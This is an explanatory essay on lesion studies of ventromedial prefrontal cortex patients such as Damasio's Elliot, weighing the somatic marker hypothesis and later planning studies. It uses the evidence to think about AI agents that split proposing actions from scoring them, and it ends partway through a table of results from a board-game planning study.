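# Separating plan generation from plan evaluation: what brain-lesion studies show, and what they suggest about AI agents

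## What is the difference between making a plan and judging it?

In *Descartes' Error* (1994), Damasio describes a man he calls Elliot, whose frontal lobes were damaged by a brain tumour. Elliot could still think of many workable solutions to a social problem. After one session of this, he smiled and added, "And after all this, I still wouldn't know what to do!"

Neurologists have described people like Elliot since the nineteenth century. They have damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex (vmPFC), the lower middle part of the frontal lobes. Such patients often do well on tests of intelligence, memory and language, but lose jobs, savings and marriages through bad decisions. Many researchers have read these cases as evidence that some parts of the brain make plans and others judge them. Designers of AI agents, programs that pursue a goal over many steps, often use a similar split, with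 one component to propose actions and another to score them. So the patients might show how an agent would behave if it could still plan well but its judgement failed. That depends on whether the patients' planning survives the damage and whether faulty judgement causes their bad decisions, and researchers still argue over both.

Plan generation means producing candidate courses of action and predicting where each one leads. Plan evaluation means assigning worth to those plans, or to their predicted outcomes, so that the planner can choose one. The evaluator is whatever part of a brain or an AI system assigns the worth. For example, a person considering a loan at 20 per cent interest may predict, as part of generation, that the debt will double in about four years. They evaluate the loan when they judge how bad that would be.

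Reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which a system learns by trial and error from a numerical signal, has its own words for these parts, and a waiter's evening will do to explain them. Reward is the signal itself: the tip that a table leaves. A value function is an estimate of all the reward still to come from a given situation. At eight o'clock, with the room half full and rain starting, that might be another £60. In symbols,

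$$V(s) = E[\,r_1 + \gamma r_2 + \gamma^2 r_3 + \dots]$$

where s is the situation, the r's are the rewards still to come, E takes the average over the ways the evening could go, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. The critic is the component that learns this estimate. Suppose the waiter expected £60, then takes £10 from one table and now expects £40 from the rest of the night. Ignoring the discount, the evening is running £10 short, and the critic lowers its estimate for rainy evenings at eight. The actor, or policy, is the component that chooses, here by settling which table to serve next.

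A reward model is useful when there is no direct measure of success like a tip. Engineers train a network on past ratings to predict how people, or some other grader, would score an AI system's output. In the restaurant, this would be a new manager who has read old comment cards and guesses how diners would rate a dish nobody has ordered yet. Critics and reward models are both evaluators, but an actor is not quite a plan generator, because many actors go straight from situation to action without listing candidates.

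### Three plans and five evaluators

Suppose a man has some savings and thinks of three things to do with them. Plan A is to pay off an expensive loan, plan B is to leave the money in the bank, and plan C is to put it into an acquaintance's new business. Their true overall worth to him is 10, 6 and 2. He has correctly foreseen where each plan leads, so any mistake in his choice comes from his evaluator. He takes whichever plan his evaluator scores highest.

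| State of the evaluator | Scores for A, B, C | What he chooses | Average true worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faithful | 10, 6, 2 | A every time | 10 |
| Flat | 5, 5, 5 | Any of them at random, or nothing | 6, if he picks at random |
| Noisy | 10, 6, 2, each with 5 added or subtracted on a coin toss | A five times in eight, B twice, C once | 8 |
| Out of date | 4, 8, 2 | B every time | 6 |
| Fixed on one attribute | 1, 3, 9 | C every time | 2 |

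For a choice like this one, a faithful evaluator only has to rank the plans correctly. Scores of 100, 60 and 20 would lead to the same plan. In the noisy case, A can lose only if its coin falls badly and drops its score to 5. B then wins if its coin falls well, and C wins only if B's coin falls badly and C's falls well. The out-of-date scores were accurate some years ago, when the loan was cheap and the bank paid good interest. The evaluator in the last row responds only to the size of the promised gain.

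The flat and out-of-date evaluators both average 6, so you could not tell them apart from how well the man did. His choices over many repetitions would show the difference, because he wavers or varies his choices with flat scores but keeps picking B with out-of-date ones. The flat evaluator is an example of a degraded evaluator, whose judgements are weak, absent or noisy, with no consistent direction of error. The out-of-date one is miscalibrated, which means its judgements are clear but systematically wrong about some kinds of plan. As long as the noise affects all plans equally, a degraded evaluator does no worse on average than choosing at random, while a miscalibrated one can do much worse, as the last row shows. Scoring each plan nine times and averaging the results would cut the noise to about a third, but it would not correct out-of-date scores.

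People who rate all their options about equally could choose quickly by drawing lots, but they may not think of it. Johnson (2004), in *Thinking Faster*, quotes Damasio's account of a patient who had to pick one of two dates for his next appointment. The man spent most of half an hour going through reasons for and against each date, including the likely weather.

Descriptions of vmPFC patients fit different rows of the table. Damasio suspected that Elliot's decision-making landscape had become "hopelessly flat". *Advances in understanding ventromedial prefrontal function* (Fellows, 2007) describes "a degraded ability to compare the value of decision options", which fits a noisy evaluator as well as a flat one. *Human lesion studies of ventromedial prefrontal cortex* (Schneider and Koenigs, 2017) reviews an experiment in which patients kept choosing foods even after they had just eaten their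 fill of them, which looks more like an out-of-date evaluator.

### Where planning and judging run together

Real planning seldom follows the man's order of drawing up a list first and scoring it afterwards. With ten possible moves at each of five steps, there are 100,000 sequences, far too many to think through. A planner who scores the moves at every step and follows up only the best two is left with 32. Computer scientists call this value-guided search. It makes evaluation part of generation, because low scores rule out branches before the planner has explored them, and a high enough score ends the search.

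Damasio (1996), in *The somatic marker hypothesis and the possible functions of the prefrontal cortex*, gives evaluation much the same double role in the brain. In his theory, a somatic marker is a bodily feeling, or the brain's simulation of one, that becomes attached to an option and biases choice for or against it. Markers supply the "go, stop, and turn signals" of planning. They narrow the options before slower reasoning begins, and they also support attention and working memory, so that a person can keep a predicted outcome in mind long enough to compare it with others. *Two Myths about Somatic Markers* makes a related point by dividing decision making into several stages and suggesting that markers may play a role in more than one of them.

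If that is right, damage to evaluation can look like damage to generation. Paying off the loan might begin with an unpleasant call to the lender. If the man's evaluator scores that call too harshly, he stops considering the plan early and lists only plans B and C, and a psychologist concludes that he has a poor imagination. Damage to generation can just as easily look like damage to evaluation. A man who wrongly predicts that the new business will triple his money will choose plan C, even if he values that outcome normally.

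A psychologist can test judgment by giving a person all three plans with their consequences written out and recording only the choice, or test plan-making by counting the plans a person produces when they don't have to choose one. Most of the social tests that Elliot passed were of the second kind, so we can infer little from them about how he would have chosen. Schneider and Koenigs also report that later groups of vmPFC patients came up with fewer workable options than healthy people did. The damage may harm generation directly, or a weak evaluator may fail to guide the search for options, and counting options can't distinguish between these explanations.

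### What brain damage can show

Scans of healthy people show which brain regions are active during a task, while studies of lesions, which are local injuries to brain tissue, can show which regions the task needs. Moore, Demeyere and colleagues (2023), in *Lesion mapping in neuropsychological research*, count this as the chief advantage of studying lesions. But researchers can't assign brain injuries at random, so patients also differ in age, habits and earlier illnesses, any of which might explain a poor score. *How to Characterize the Function of a Brain Region* therefore classes the method as only quasi-experimental.

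This is why a good study includes patients with damage elsewhere in the brain. They have also been through illness, hospital and often surgery, so a problem they do not share is unlikely to come from brain injury in general. Damasio's 1996 paper describes such an experiment. Researchers showed calm and disturbing pictures to healthy people, patients with damage outside the frontal lobes and vmPFC patients, and measured small changes in the sweat on their skin. All three groups reacted to a loud noise, but only the vmPFC patients failed to react to the disturbing pictures, which suggests that the problem is fairly specific to vmPFC damage. However, the researchers included only vmPFC patients who already made bad decisions in daily life, so the experiment does not show how many others with similar damage would have reacted normally.

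Suppose next that vmPFC patients list options as well as anyone but choose badly. Neuropsychologists call this pattern, in which damage impairs one task and spares another, a single dissociation. It doesn't show that separate parts of the brain do the listing and the choosing, because choosing may simply be harder. Davies (2010), in *Double Dissociation*, borrows an example from the neuropsychologist Tim Shallice of a patient who can read common words but not rare ones. Nobody would propose a separate reading system for rare words on this evidence, since rare words are harder to read.

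A double dissociation, in which damage A impairs task 1 but spares task 2 and damage B does the reverse, is stronger evidence. The classic example comes from memory research. After surgeons removed parts of both temporal lobes, a patient known as HM could repeat six digits in order but could not commit new events to long-term memory. Another patient, KF, could recall only the first of two digits after a head injury, yet learned new pairs of words normally. Davies explains that KF's case made it hard to maintain the view, held by most psychologists in the 1960s, that memories reach the long-term store through the short-term one. The equivalent for planning would be a second group of patients who choose well among ready-made options but cannot generate their own.

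A double dissociation can appear even when a single system does both the listing and the choosing. Suppose that listing survives mild damage and then collapses, while choosing declines steadily. A mildly injured patient might score 90 on listing and 60 on choosing, and a severely injured one 10 and 30. The first patient is better at listing than choosing and the second shows the reverse, but they differ only in how much of the system is damaged. In the analysis that Davies takes from Shallice, a cross-over between the patients would rule out this single-system explanation. The severely injured patient would have to score above the mildly injured patient's 60 on choosing.

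The method also assumes that the mind has parts that can fail separately, that injury removes parts without causing the rest to reorganise, and that everyone had much the same arrangement of parts before injury. Davies thinks that no pattern of damage proves a theory of those parts, and that a double dissociation is useful because it makes one explanation better than its rivals. Some critics think even this is too generous. *Double Dissociation and Isolable Cognitive Processes* describes a simple electrical system that researchers damaged piece by piece, and concludes that double dissociations would typically fail to reveal such a system's actual modules.

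Researchers can apply the same logic to software, as *Systematic perturbation of an artificial neural network* (2022) does. Unlike neurologists, who have to work with whatever injuries their patients have, they can choose the lesion and start again from an undamaged copy.

### The region, and how people come to damage it

The vmPFC lies behind the forehead and above the eye sockets, near the midline between the brain's two halves. Schneider and Koenigs define it as the lower half of the prefrontal cortex's inner surface plus the inner part of its underside. This area includes areas 11, 12 and 25 on the standard numbered map of the cortex, and parts of areas 10 and 32. The region has no agreed border. In many patient studies, the name refers to damage that includes much of the neighbouring orbitofrontal cortex, whereas in brain-scanning studies it often refers only to a smaller patch on the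 inner surface.

The connections of the orbital prefrontal cortex suit it to judging worth. According to Fellows, it receives signals about taste, smell and sight, and sends signals to circuits that process reward. It is also linked to the amygdala and hypothalamus, which deal with emotion and bodily needs, and to the rest of the prefrontal cortex, which does much of the work of pursuing a goal. Fellows compares the region to an accountant who works for an executive, though its connections show only that it could do that job.

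Damage to the vmPFC has four main causes, and each affects the evidence differently. Surgeons remove meningiomas, tumours of the brain's lining, from beneath the frontal lobes, and the resulting lesions tend to be stable and to affect both sides. But these tumours grow slowly, which gives the brain time to adapt and makes it harder to assume that nothing has reorganised. A burst aneurysm on the anterior communicating artery causes damage quickly, but the damage is often diffuse and further back, and the surgeon's metal clip can blur later scans. Strokes in the anterior cerebral artery usually affect only one side. Head injuries tend to tear nerve fibres all over the brain, so a patient's problems may have little to do with the vmPFC in particular. Moore and colleagues add that when two areas are always damaged together, no statistical method can separate their functions using lesion data.

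The groups are also small. The eight studies whose lesion maps Schneider and Koenigs reproduce each had five to ten vmPFC patients, and several reached even that number only by combining patients whose brain damage had different causes. Schneider and Koenigs cite one comparison that supports combining them, in which patients with frontal-lobe tumours and patients with frontal-lobe strokes did equally well on four standard tests of reasoning and mental control. Other comparisons found differences. Patients with vmPFC damage also tend to pass standard tests anyway, so equal scores are weak evidence that the cause of the damage doesn't affect how patients judge their options.

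## What did the first patients show, and how did Damasio explain it?

Much of the early evidence about the vmPFC comes from Damasio's patient Elliot. Paul Eslinger and Damasio first described him in 1985 as "EVR", and *Impaired social response reversal* (2000) calls his probably the best-documented case of changed emotion and behaviour after orbitofrontal damage. Phineas Gage, a railway foreman who survived an iron rod through the front of his brain in 1848, is more famous, but nobody tested him scientifically, and later storytellers may have exaggerated how his life turned out.

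Elliot had a family and a successful career in accounting before he began to have severe headaches and trouble concentrating. He had a meningioma the size of a small orange, which had grown in the midline above his nose and was pressing both frontal lobes upwards. When he was 35, surgeons removed the tumour along with the frontal tissue it had damaged. Later scans showed that the damage was worst in the vmPFC, on both sides. On the right, Elliot had also lost the white matter in the core of the lobe, which stopped much of the right frontal cortex from working, so his case does not isolate the effects of vmPFC damage. The areas that control movement and speech survived, as did the basal forebrain, which memory depends on.

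### Slow over small choices, rash over large ones

After the operation, Elliot needed prompting to get up and go to work. When sorting a client's documents, he might spend the whole day reading one of them, or an afternoon deciding whether to sort them by date, size or relevance. Advice from colleagues made no difference, and his employer dismissed him. He then lost other jobs.

In *Two Myths about Somatic Markers*, the philosophers Stefan Linquist and Jordan Bartol quote more examples from the 1985 report. Elliot took about two hours to get ready in the morning. Choosing a restaurant could also take hours, because he went over how the tables were arranged, what food was on offer, what the place felt like and how it was run. Even driving round to check which ones were crowded did not settle the matter.

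Elliot was much less careful with his money. *Descartes' Error* describes a string of new businesses, from house-building to managing investments. Despite several warnings from friends, he put all his savings into one of them with a disreputable partner, and it went bankrupt. His marriage ended, he married a woman his family and friends disapproved of, and that marriage soon ended too.

A good explanation of Elliot's troubles has to account for both his dithering and his rashness without assuming any loss of intelligence. His IQ was in the superior range. He could remember groups of three consonants perfectly after counting backwards for up to 18 seconds. In the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, a person sorts cards by colour, shape or number and has to notice when the examiner changes the rule. Many people with frontal damage keep following the old rule, but Elliot completed six rounds in 70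 cards. Doctors at another hospital had also found nothing wrong on standard tests. They concluded that his problems were psychological and recommended psychotherapy, which did not help.

Damasio concentrated on Elliot's intellect at first. He noticed only later that Elliot described the collapse of his life calmly, like an onlooker, and that the stories upset Damasio more than they upset Elliot. Elliot said that subjects which used to stir strong feelings in him no longer did. By 1994 Damasio's group had studied twelve patients with similar damage, and all of them had both poor decision-making and flat emotion. This association does not show that flat emotion causes poor decisions, because the same damage could cause each of them separately.

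### Saver's five tests

Elliot might have decided badly because he no longer knew how people behave or what consequences actions have. Eslinger had already asked him whether he would steal if he needed cash and was almost certain not to be caught, and whether he would buy or sell a company's shares given their recent performance. Elliot answered much as the laboratory staff did. Jeffrey Saver then gave him five more controlled tests, which Saver and Damasio published in 1991.

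In the test of generating options, Elliot heard about four awkward situations. In one, a character has broken a spouse's flowerpot and wants to keep the spouse from getting angry. The examiner counted how many different, relevant solutions Elliot gave, first unprompted and then after questions such as "What else can he do?" He did at least as well as the control group both with and without prompting. According to Linquist and Bartol, he gave significantly more options than the controls.

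The test of consequences used four stories in which a character faces a temptation, such as when a bank teller hands over too much money. Elliot had to say how each story might continue and what the character would be thinking. The examiner scored how often Elliot mentioned the consequences of a choice, and Elliot scored higher than the controls.

For the means-ends test, Elliot heard the beginning and end of ten stories and had to fill in the middle. In one story, a character moves to a new neighbourhood and ends up with many good friends. Elliot was scored on how many effective steps he gave for reaching the ending. He did extremely well, and Linquist and Bartol report that his steps were more relevant than those of the controls. He was also as good as the controls at predicting social events. For each of thirty cartoons, he chose which of three pictures showed what would most likely happen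 next.

The last test asked for moral judgements, such as whether a man should steal a drug to save his dying wife, and the reasons for them. Examiners grade the reasons on a five-stage scale, from avoiding punishment at stage 1 to respecting individual rights and a social contract at stage 5. Elliot scored between stages 4 and 5. By age 36, about 89 per cent of middle-class American men reach stage 3 or 4, and the other 11 per cent reach stage 5, so his moral reasoning was at least as advanced as that of most men his age.

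These results are better evidence that plan generation can survive vmPFC damage than any result from the Iowa Gambling Task, in which players choose cards from four decks. Players are given the decks, so they don't have to think up any options. If a patient keeps choosing a losing deck, the researcher can't tell from the choice alone whether the patient failed to foresee the losses or foresaw them and did not mind. Saver asked Elliot to produce options and predict events without making him act on them. Elliot did this well and still said he wouldn't know what to do, as we would expect if generation survives and evaluation fails.

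However, a person can score highly for generating options partly because they evaluate them poorly. When asked how to persuade a friend to watch a different television programme, Elliot suggested changing the channel, telling the friend to leave and taking turns to choose. If none of that worked, he said, they could "just get rid of the TV set". Most people could think of that last idea but would probably reject it before saying it. The examiners counted only relevant solutions, which limits the problem, but they did not score their quality.

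The tests also left out much of what makes real plans difficult. Elliot had nothing to gain or lose, and the imaginary people never reacted to what he proposed. In real life, an apology for the flowerpot might make the spouse angrier, and Elliot would then need new options. *Descartes' Error* acknowledges this, and adds that real decisions often unfold over a longer time and depend on sights and sounds as well as words.

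Saver also tested only one patient, Elliot, who was unusually intelligent. Nobody gave Elliot these tests before his tumour, so a score equal to the controls' could still be a decline for him. *Deficits in Social Knowledge Following Damage to Ventromedial Prefrontal Cortex* objects that claims of intact social knowledge rest on single cases or very small groups. It reports that vmPFC patients were worse than healthy people at interpreting nonverbal signs of emotion, a deficit that Saver's mostly verbal tests would have missed. Later tests of planning in larger groups also gave less encouraging results.

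### Knowing that a picture is horrible

Damasio needed a way to measure the missing emotion. In *Individuals with sociopathic behavior caused by frontal damage fail to respond autonomically*, Damasio, Tranel and Damasio (1990) reported that vmPFC patients showed no skin response to disturbing images. They measured how easily a weak electric current passed through the skin, which increases with emotion because the sweat glands become slightly more active. Each person sat still and watched hundreds of slides in silence, mostly dull landscapes or abstract patterns, with an occasional disturbing picture.

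The patients had been paying attention. Afterwards they could describe the disturbing pictures, say that one was frightening or sad, and recall roughly when it had appeared. One patient said he knew the pictures ought to disturb him but they had not. The results were the same when the researchers repeated the experiment with other pictures and other people, and later with the same people. So the patients could recognise that a scene was horrible without having most people's bodily reaction to it.

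But when the patients described the pictures aloud while looking at them, their skin responses were normal. Linquist and Bartol highlight this result, which is easy to overlook because Damasio's book discusses only the silent viewing. It shows that the damage had not completely cut the connection between understanding a scene and reacting to it. Damasio and colleagues interpreted the silent result as a failure to react to what the scenes implied. Linquist and Bartol reply that healthy viewers may have been reacting to the pictures themselves, not to their implications. They add that nobody in the experiment had to make a decision, and they suspect that the patients have trouble perceiving that something in front of them matters.

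The result also makes Saver's tests harder to interpret, because Elliot answered most of them aloud. If describing a scene can restore a patient's bodily reaction, Elliot may have reacted more or less normally while he listed options and consequences. His good scores would then be evidence that he could generate plans while his evaluator was working, but little evidence about whether he could do so without one. Measuring his skin responses during the tests would have helped settle this.

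Later studies only partly support the idea that these patients do not feel. Schneider and Koenigs cite experiments in which vmPFC patients also reacted weakly to moving music and while waiting for a startling sound. But in another study, patients reported normal feelings when researchers tried to put them into different moods, and they generally had more negative feelings than other people. In one study of regret after a losing gamble, patients reported less regret than healthy people, but a later study found normal regret in vmPFC patients and reduced regret in patients with damage further to the side, in the lateral orbitofrontal cortex. Some of the emotional flatness Damasio saw may therefore come from damage beyond the vmPFC.

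### How a somatic marker is supposed to work

Damasio proposes that vmPFC patients have lost the use of somatic markers. The man in the earlier example, who might put his savings into an acquaintance's business, may once have lent money to a charming colleague, lost it, and felt sick about it for weeks. In Damasio's theory, the man's vmPFC would have learned from this to link that kind of situation with that kind of bodily state. It would have stored only the link. Other parts of the brain hold the facts about the loan and produce the sick feeling, and the link lets the facts trigger the feeling.

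The acquaintance makes an offer, and the man imagines handing over his savings and losing them, which activates the old link. The vmPFC signals the amygdala and other regions that control the body's reactions, and his heart speeds up and his stomach tightens. The parts of the cortex that sense the body register these changes while he still has the loss in mind, so the unpleasant feeling marks the loss as bad. Damasio calls this route the body loop.

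In the "as-if" loop, the vmPFC and amygdala bypass the body and signal directly to the brain areas that sense it. Those areas take on roughly the pattern they would have had if the man's stomach had really tightened. Damasio thinks children depend mainly on real bodily changes, and that people use the loop more as they grow up and encounter similar situations again.

With either loop, the man may notice the marker as a gut feeling against the deal. If he doesn't notice it, it can still influence him, perhaps through brain chemicals such as dopamine. Markers can also be positive. The owner of a failing firm might accept lower pay and longer hours because the thought of rescuing the firm feels good. Damasio does not expect markers to make the whole decision, since the person still has to reason about the remaining options.

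Damasio expects that without markers, options become "virtually equalized". The person then has to compare them by logic alone, which is slow and requires keeping many gains and losses in memory at once. *Descartes' Error* also suggests that a patient's preferences may instead shift too quickly to last until a choice. The patient's evaluations would then be unstable rather than nearly equal, but evaluation would be impaired in both cases.

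The as-if loop makes the theory harder to test in healthy people. Someone whose skin shows no response before a choice may still have received a marker through the as-if loop, and a skin response may have had no effect on the choice. The prediction for vmPFC patients is clearer. Both loops begin with links stored in the vmPFC, so serious damage there should weaken both kinds of marker. Many researchers have tried to test this by measuring skin responses before card choices, and Dunn, Dalgleish and Lawrence observe in *The somatic marker hypothesis* that the evidence for the theory comes largely from the Iowa Gambling Task.

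### One theory or thirty-eight?

Linquist and Bartol argue that Damasio has put forward many hypotheses under one name. Markers might help a person notice that a decision is due, think up options, pick out relevant considerations, stop deliberating, give each option a value, or rank the options. For each of these six tasks, they could improve speed, accuracy or both, which makes 18 versions. Markers might instead supply the motivation to act on a decision, which makes 19. Damasio sometimes describes markers as necessary and sometimes as merely helpful, which doubles the total to 38.

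These differences affect what counts as evidence. In 1985, Eslinger and Damasio considered whether Elliot failed to recognise problems in daily life or failed to turn his plans into action. By 1990, Damasio and his colleagues were comparing only two explanations: that such patients can't bring the implications of a situation to mind, or that they can't mark those implications as good or bad. In 1991, Saver and Damasio treated failing to choose, choosing badly and failing to carry out a choice as a single possible fault. Linquist and Bartol find no good reason in the data for these changes. In *How do Somatic Markers Feature in Decision Making?* (2015), Bartol and Linquist add evidence that other scientists have also interpreted the hypothesis in different ways.

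If Elliot has no working markers, we can reject the version of Damasio's explanation in which markers are strictly necessary for making decisions, because Elliot chose a business partner and a second wife. The other versions need to be compared with what he did in the laboratory and at home.

If markers mainly prune the list of options, someone without them should produce long lists that include some poor ideas, and should take a long time to work through them. This fits Elliot's suggestions about the television and the hours he spent choosing restaurants, but it doesn't explain the bankruptcy as well. His friends had told him what was wrong with his partner, and a man who reasons slowly through every option should still have reached that objection. Markers are also supposed to support attention and working memory, so losing them should, if anything, make the lists shorter, but Elliot's were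 at least as long as other people's.

If markers give options their value, a person without them should be able to describe every restaurant in detail and still have no favourite. This version fits Elliot's indecision best. We might also expect him to struggle with moral dilemmas, but the reports conflict on whether he did. In one dilemma from the 1985 study, Elliot had to say whether a psychiatrist was wrong to refuse to treat a man who had killed and eaten his companion after a shipwreck. He said yes, because a psychiatrist has a duty to treat patients, not to judge them. Eslinger and Damasio wrote that he always answered such questions "without hesitation". In 1991, however, Saver and Damasio wrote that he was reluctant to choose and needed prompting, which they took as a sign that his difficulty lay in choosing. They did not measure how long he hesitated.

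Even a quick answer to the psychiatrist's case would not prove that Elliot's evaluator was healthy, because he could reach it by applying a rule he had learned long ago. He could not use such a rule to work out which restaurant he would enjoy more. Linquist and Bartol therefore go too far when they treat his test results as evidence that the central stages of his decision making were intact. The results do suggest that he could think of options and consequences, at least when talking about them. But he had to say what should be done only on the moral test, and even there he did not have to say what he wanted for himself.

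Linquist and Bartol think it more likely that markers act at the start or end of a decision, either by alerting a person that one is due or by moving them to carry it out. Failing to notice decisions would explain why Elliot did well in a laboratory, where the examiner announces each problem in words. It also fits the skin responses that returned when patients described the pictures, and the days when Elliot kept reading one document and never returned to his sorting. But it does not explain his bankruptcy, since his friends had plainly warned him of the danger, or the hours he spent on choices he had clearly noticed. Linquist and Bartol suggest that his damaged vmPFC might behave like a loose wire, which sometimes carries no current and sometimes sparks when it shouldn't. A fault like that could explain almost any mixture of behaviour, so Elliot's behaviour is only weak evidence for it.

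A failure to act on decisions would explain why Elliot needed prompting in the morning. *Descartes' Error* describes a clearer example, a New York stockbroker whom the neurologist Richard Brickner studied in 1932. After surgeons removed large parts of both his frontal lobes, the man made plans for returning to work but never carried out even the simplest of them. Dunn and colleagues raise the related possibility that vmPFC patients don't care enough about bad outcomes to avoid them. But Elliot started businesses and invested everything he had, so he could act on some plans. And after listing his options in the laboratory, he said he didn't know what to do, rather than that he knew and couldn't make himself do it.

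The weighing version can explain both Elliot's indecision and his rashness with one further assumption. In their 1990 paper, Damasio and his colleagues proposed that the vmPFC is especially important for bodily reactions to delayed outcomes, rather than immediate ones. A patient who lost only those reactions would still feel the pull of a large, immediate gain but little about losses that might come later. His evaluator would be miscalibrated, consistently overrating plans with large immediate gains. He would be rash when one option had much more immediate appeal than the others, as the new business may have had, and indecisive when several had about the same appeal, as with the restaurants. This fits Elliot's history quite well, but Damasio developed the theory to explain that history, so it needs testing on other patients.

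## Is the ability to plan really spared?

Elliot did well on Saver's tests, but the examiner supplied every problem and Elliot never had to carry out a solution. Running errands is closer to everyday planning, because a person has to choose the order, keep to the rules and remember what is left to do. Shallice and Burgess (1991), in *Deficits in strategy application following frontal lobe damage in man*, tried this with three people whose head injuries had damaged the prefrontal cortex. All three scored well on perception, language and intelligence, and two also did well on other tests of the frontal lobes. But they had severe difficulty fitting several simple jobs into 15 to 30 minutes, and typically spent too long on individual jobs.

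Shallice and Burgess ruled out poor memory and poor motivation. They argued that the patients had formed the right intentions but could not bring them back to mind later without a reminder from their surroundings. If so, the patients could make a plan and perhaps judge it, but lost track of it while carrying it out. It is also unclear whether their injuries included the vmPFC.

*Impaired behavior on real-world tasks following damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex* (Tranel, Hathaway-Nepple and Anderson, 2007) repeated the experiment with nine patients who had vmPFC damage on both sides. Each patient had eleven tasks to complete in a shopping mall, including making six purchases and finding four pieces of information. The researchers counted failed tasks, broken rules, misunderstandings and inefficient choices as errors. The vmPFC patients made 7.6 errors on average, compared with 5.9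 for patients with other prefrontal damage, 4.5 for patients with damage elsewhere in the brain and 3.4 for healthy people. Yet they scored no worse than the other patients on intelligence tests, card sorting and other standard tests.

People with vmPFC damage can pass the usual tests and still manage a shopping trip badly. But Tranel and colleagues report no significant difference between them and the other prefrontal patients, so the problem may not be specific to the vmPFC. The groups also did not differ significantly on a laboratory version, in which they had to divide 15 minutes among six tasks. An error count also does not show why a patient made the errors. A patient who comes home without the stamps may have forgotten them, failed to fit the post office into the route, or decided that stamps were not worth the walk.

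### Imagining next weekend

To judge a plan, a person has to predict where it leads, and many patients with vmPFC damage imagine the future in less detail than other people. *Comparing and Contrasting the Cognitive Effects of Hippocampal and Ventromedial Prefrontal Cortex Damage* (McCormick, Ciaramelli and colleagues, 2018) reviews three studies of this, all of which reported a deficit. In one, patients gave poor descriptions of invented scenes, such as a bustling market, and of what they might do next weekend. In another, patients also gave fewer specific details about a picture in front of them, though this did not fully explain their difficulty imagining the future.

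Ciaramelli, De Luca and colleagues (2021), in *The role of ventromedial prefrontal cortex in reward valuation and future thinking*, give figures for ten patients who described events in response to cue words. Four Italian patients produced about 10 details specific to each future event, compared with 23 for healthy people, and six Canadian patients also produced about 10, compared with 28. The patients did not differ significantly from healthy people in how many general facts and comments they added, so they were not simply saying less about everything.

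Memory might explain some of this. The same patients also gave few details about their own past, and 7 of the 12 patients in the wider study had weak long-term memory. Eleven of the 12 had suffered a burst aneurysm, which often causes damage beyond the vmPFC, whereas Elliot's tumour had spared the basal forebrain. However, *An asymmetry in past and future mental time travel following vmPFC damage* (Ciaramelli, Anelli and Frassinetti, 2020) found that vmPFC patients had particular trouble projecting themselves into the future. In that study, participants imagined themselves at a past, present or future moment and said whether various events came before or after it.

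How well the patients do also depends on how much help they get. In *Contextual Modulation of Semantic Coherence in vmPFC Patients' Mental Constructions*, Stendardi, Reale and colleagues (2026) showed people a single object, such as a balloon, and asked them to describe a scene around it and an event that might happen there. They used software to measure how closely each sentence was related in meaning to the next. The vmPFC patients' sentences were less closely related than other people's, and their stories stayed closer to the object. But when patients started from a whole situation, such as looking for a lost watch, their sentences were more closely related than those of healthy people. Stendardi and colleagues suggest that the patients struggle to get from a balloon to the outline of a birthday party, but can build on an outline once they have one.

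Unlike Elliot, six of the seven patients who took the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test did badly on it. Patients with damage elsewhere also told short stories, so brevity is not specific to vmPFC damage. Still, the results suggest a way to reconcile Elliot's good scores with later patients' poor ones. Saver always gave Elliot a situation, such as the broken flowerpot, and in the means-ends test also gave him the ending. Those tests could easily have missed difficulty starting a plan from very little information.

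Ciaramelli, De Luca and colleagues also found that helping patients imagine the future can change their choices. They asked people to choose between a smaller imaginary sum of money now and a larger one later. Before some of the choices, people pictured an event from their own lives that might happen around the time of the later payment. The vmPFC patients had more trouble thinking of such events, so everyone could consult calendars or relatives. Picturing the event made patients more willing to wait, as it did healthy people. So a choice that looks like bad evaluation may partly result from imagining the future in too little detail.

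### A game that separates looking ahead from judging

Errands and stories mix several abilities. In *Disentangling the Component Processes in Complex Planning Impairments Following Ventromedial Prefrontal Lesions*, Holton, van Opheusden and colleagues (2025) tried to measure these abilities separately with a board game called Four-in-a-Row. Two players take turns placing a piece anywhere on a grid of four rows and nine columns, and the first to get four in a line wins. The rules are quick to learn, but there are about 12 million billion possible unfinished positions, so nobody can think through them all.

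Ten vmPFC patients, eight patients with damage elsewhere and 30 healthy people of similar age each played 40 games against a computer, which became harder or easier depending on their results. The researchers then fitted a mathematical model to each person's moves. Van Opheusden, Kuperwajs and colleagues (2023), in *Expertise increases planning depth in human gameplay*, had developed the model with healthy players. It chooses a move in five steps:

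1. It leaves some patterns on the board, such as a particular three in a row, out of all its calculations for that move. Each pattern has the same chance of being left out.
2. It scores the position that would follow each legal move, using the patterns that remain.
3. It discards moves that score far below the best one.
4. It looks further along the most promising line. It scores every legal reply, assumes that the opponent will choose the best one, and uses the result to correct the score of the original move.
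5. It repeats steps 3 and 4, with a fixed chance of stopping after each round, and then plays the move with the highest score. Occasionally it plays a random move instead.

The score in step 2 is the model's value function. From black's point of view, it is

$$V = w_{\text{centre}}f_{\text{centre}} + c_{\text{black}}\sum_i w_i f_i(\text{black}) - c_{\text{white}}\sum_i w_i f_i(\text{white}) + \varepsilon$$

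The first term adds value for pieces near the centre. Each later f counts one type of pattern: two neighbouring pieces, two pieces with a gap, three in a row or four in a row. The w's are the weights a player gives to the patterns, the c's adjust for whose turn is next, and ε is random noise.

Van Opheusden and colleagues illustrate the search with a position in which black has two promising moves, scored at 2.3 and 1.8. The model searches deeper into the first move and finds a reply by white that lowers its value to 0.3. It then searches the second move, which now has the higher score.

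Holton and colleagues reduced each person's fitted model to three measures. Planning depth is the average length of the line of play that the model considers best, and roughly measures how many moves ahead the person thinks. The feature drop rate is the chance of overlooking a pattern. Heuristic quality measures how well the person's weights agree with the true values of positions, with 1 meaning perfect agreement.

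The vmPFC patients played worse than both other groups. Their median rating was -66.0 on the Elo scale used in chess, compared with 33.5 for the patients with other lesions and 27.5 for the healthy players. The gap is about as large as the 90 points that healthy players gained over five sessions of practice in a study by van Opheusden and colleagues. Patients with more damage inside the vmPFC had lower ratings, while the total amount of brain damage made no clear difference.

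The table gives a p-value for each comparison, which is the chance of seeing a difference at least as large as the one observed if the groups were the same. Researchers usually call a difference significant if its p-value is below 0.05.

| Result for the vmPFC patients | Compared with other lesions | Compared with healthy people |
|---|---|---|
| Weaker play | 0.021 | 0.014 |
| More overlooked patterns | 0.002 | 0.001 |
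| Shallower search | 0.013 | 0.073 |
| Lower heuristic quality | 0.072 | 0.078 |

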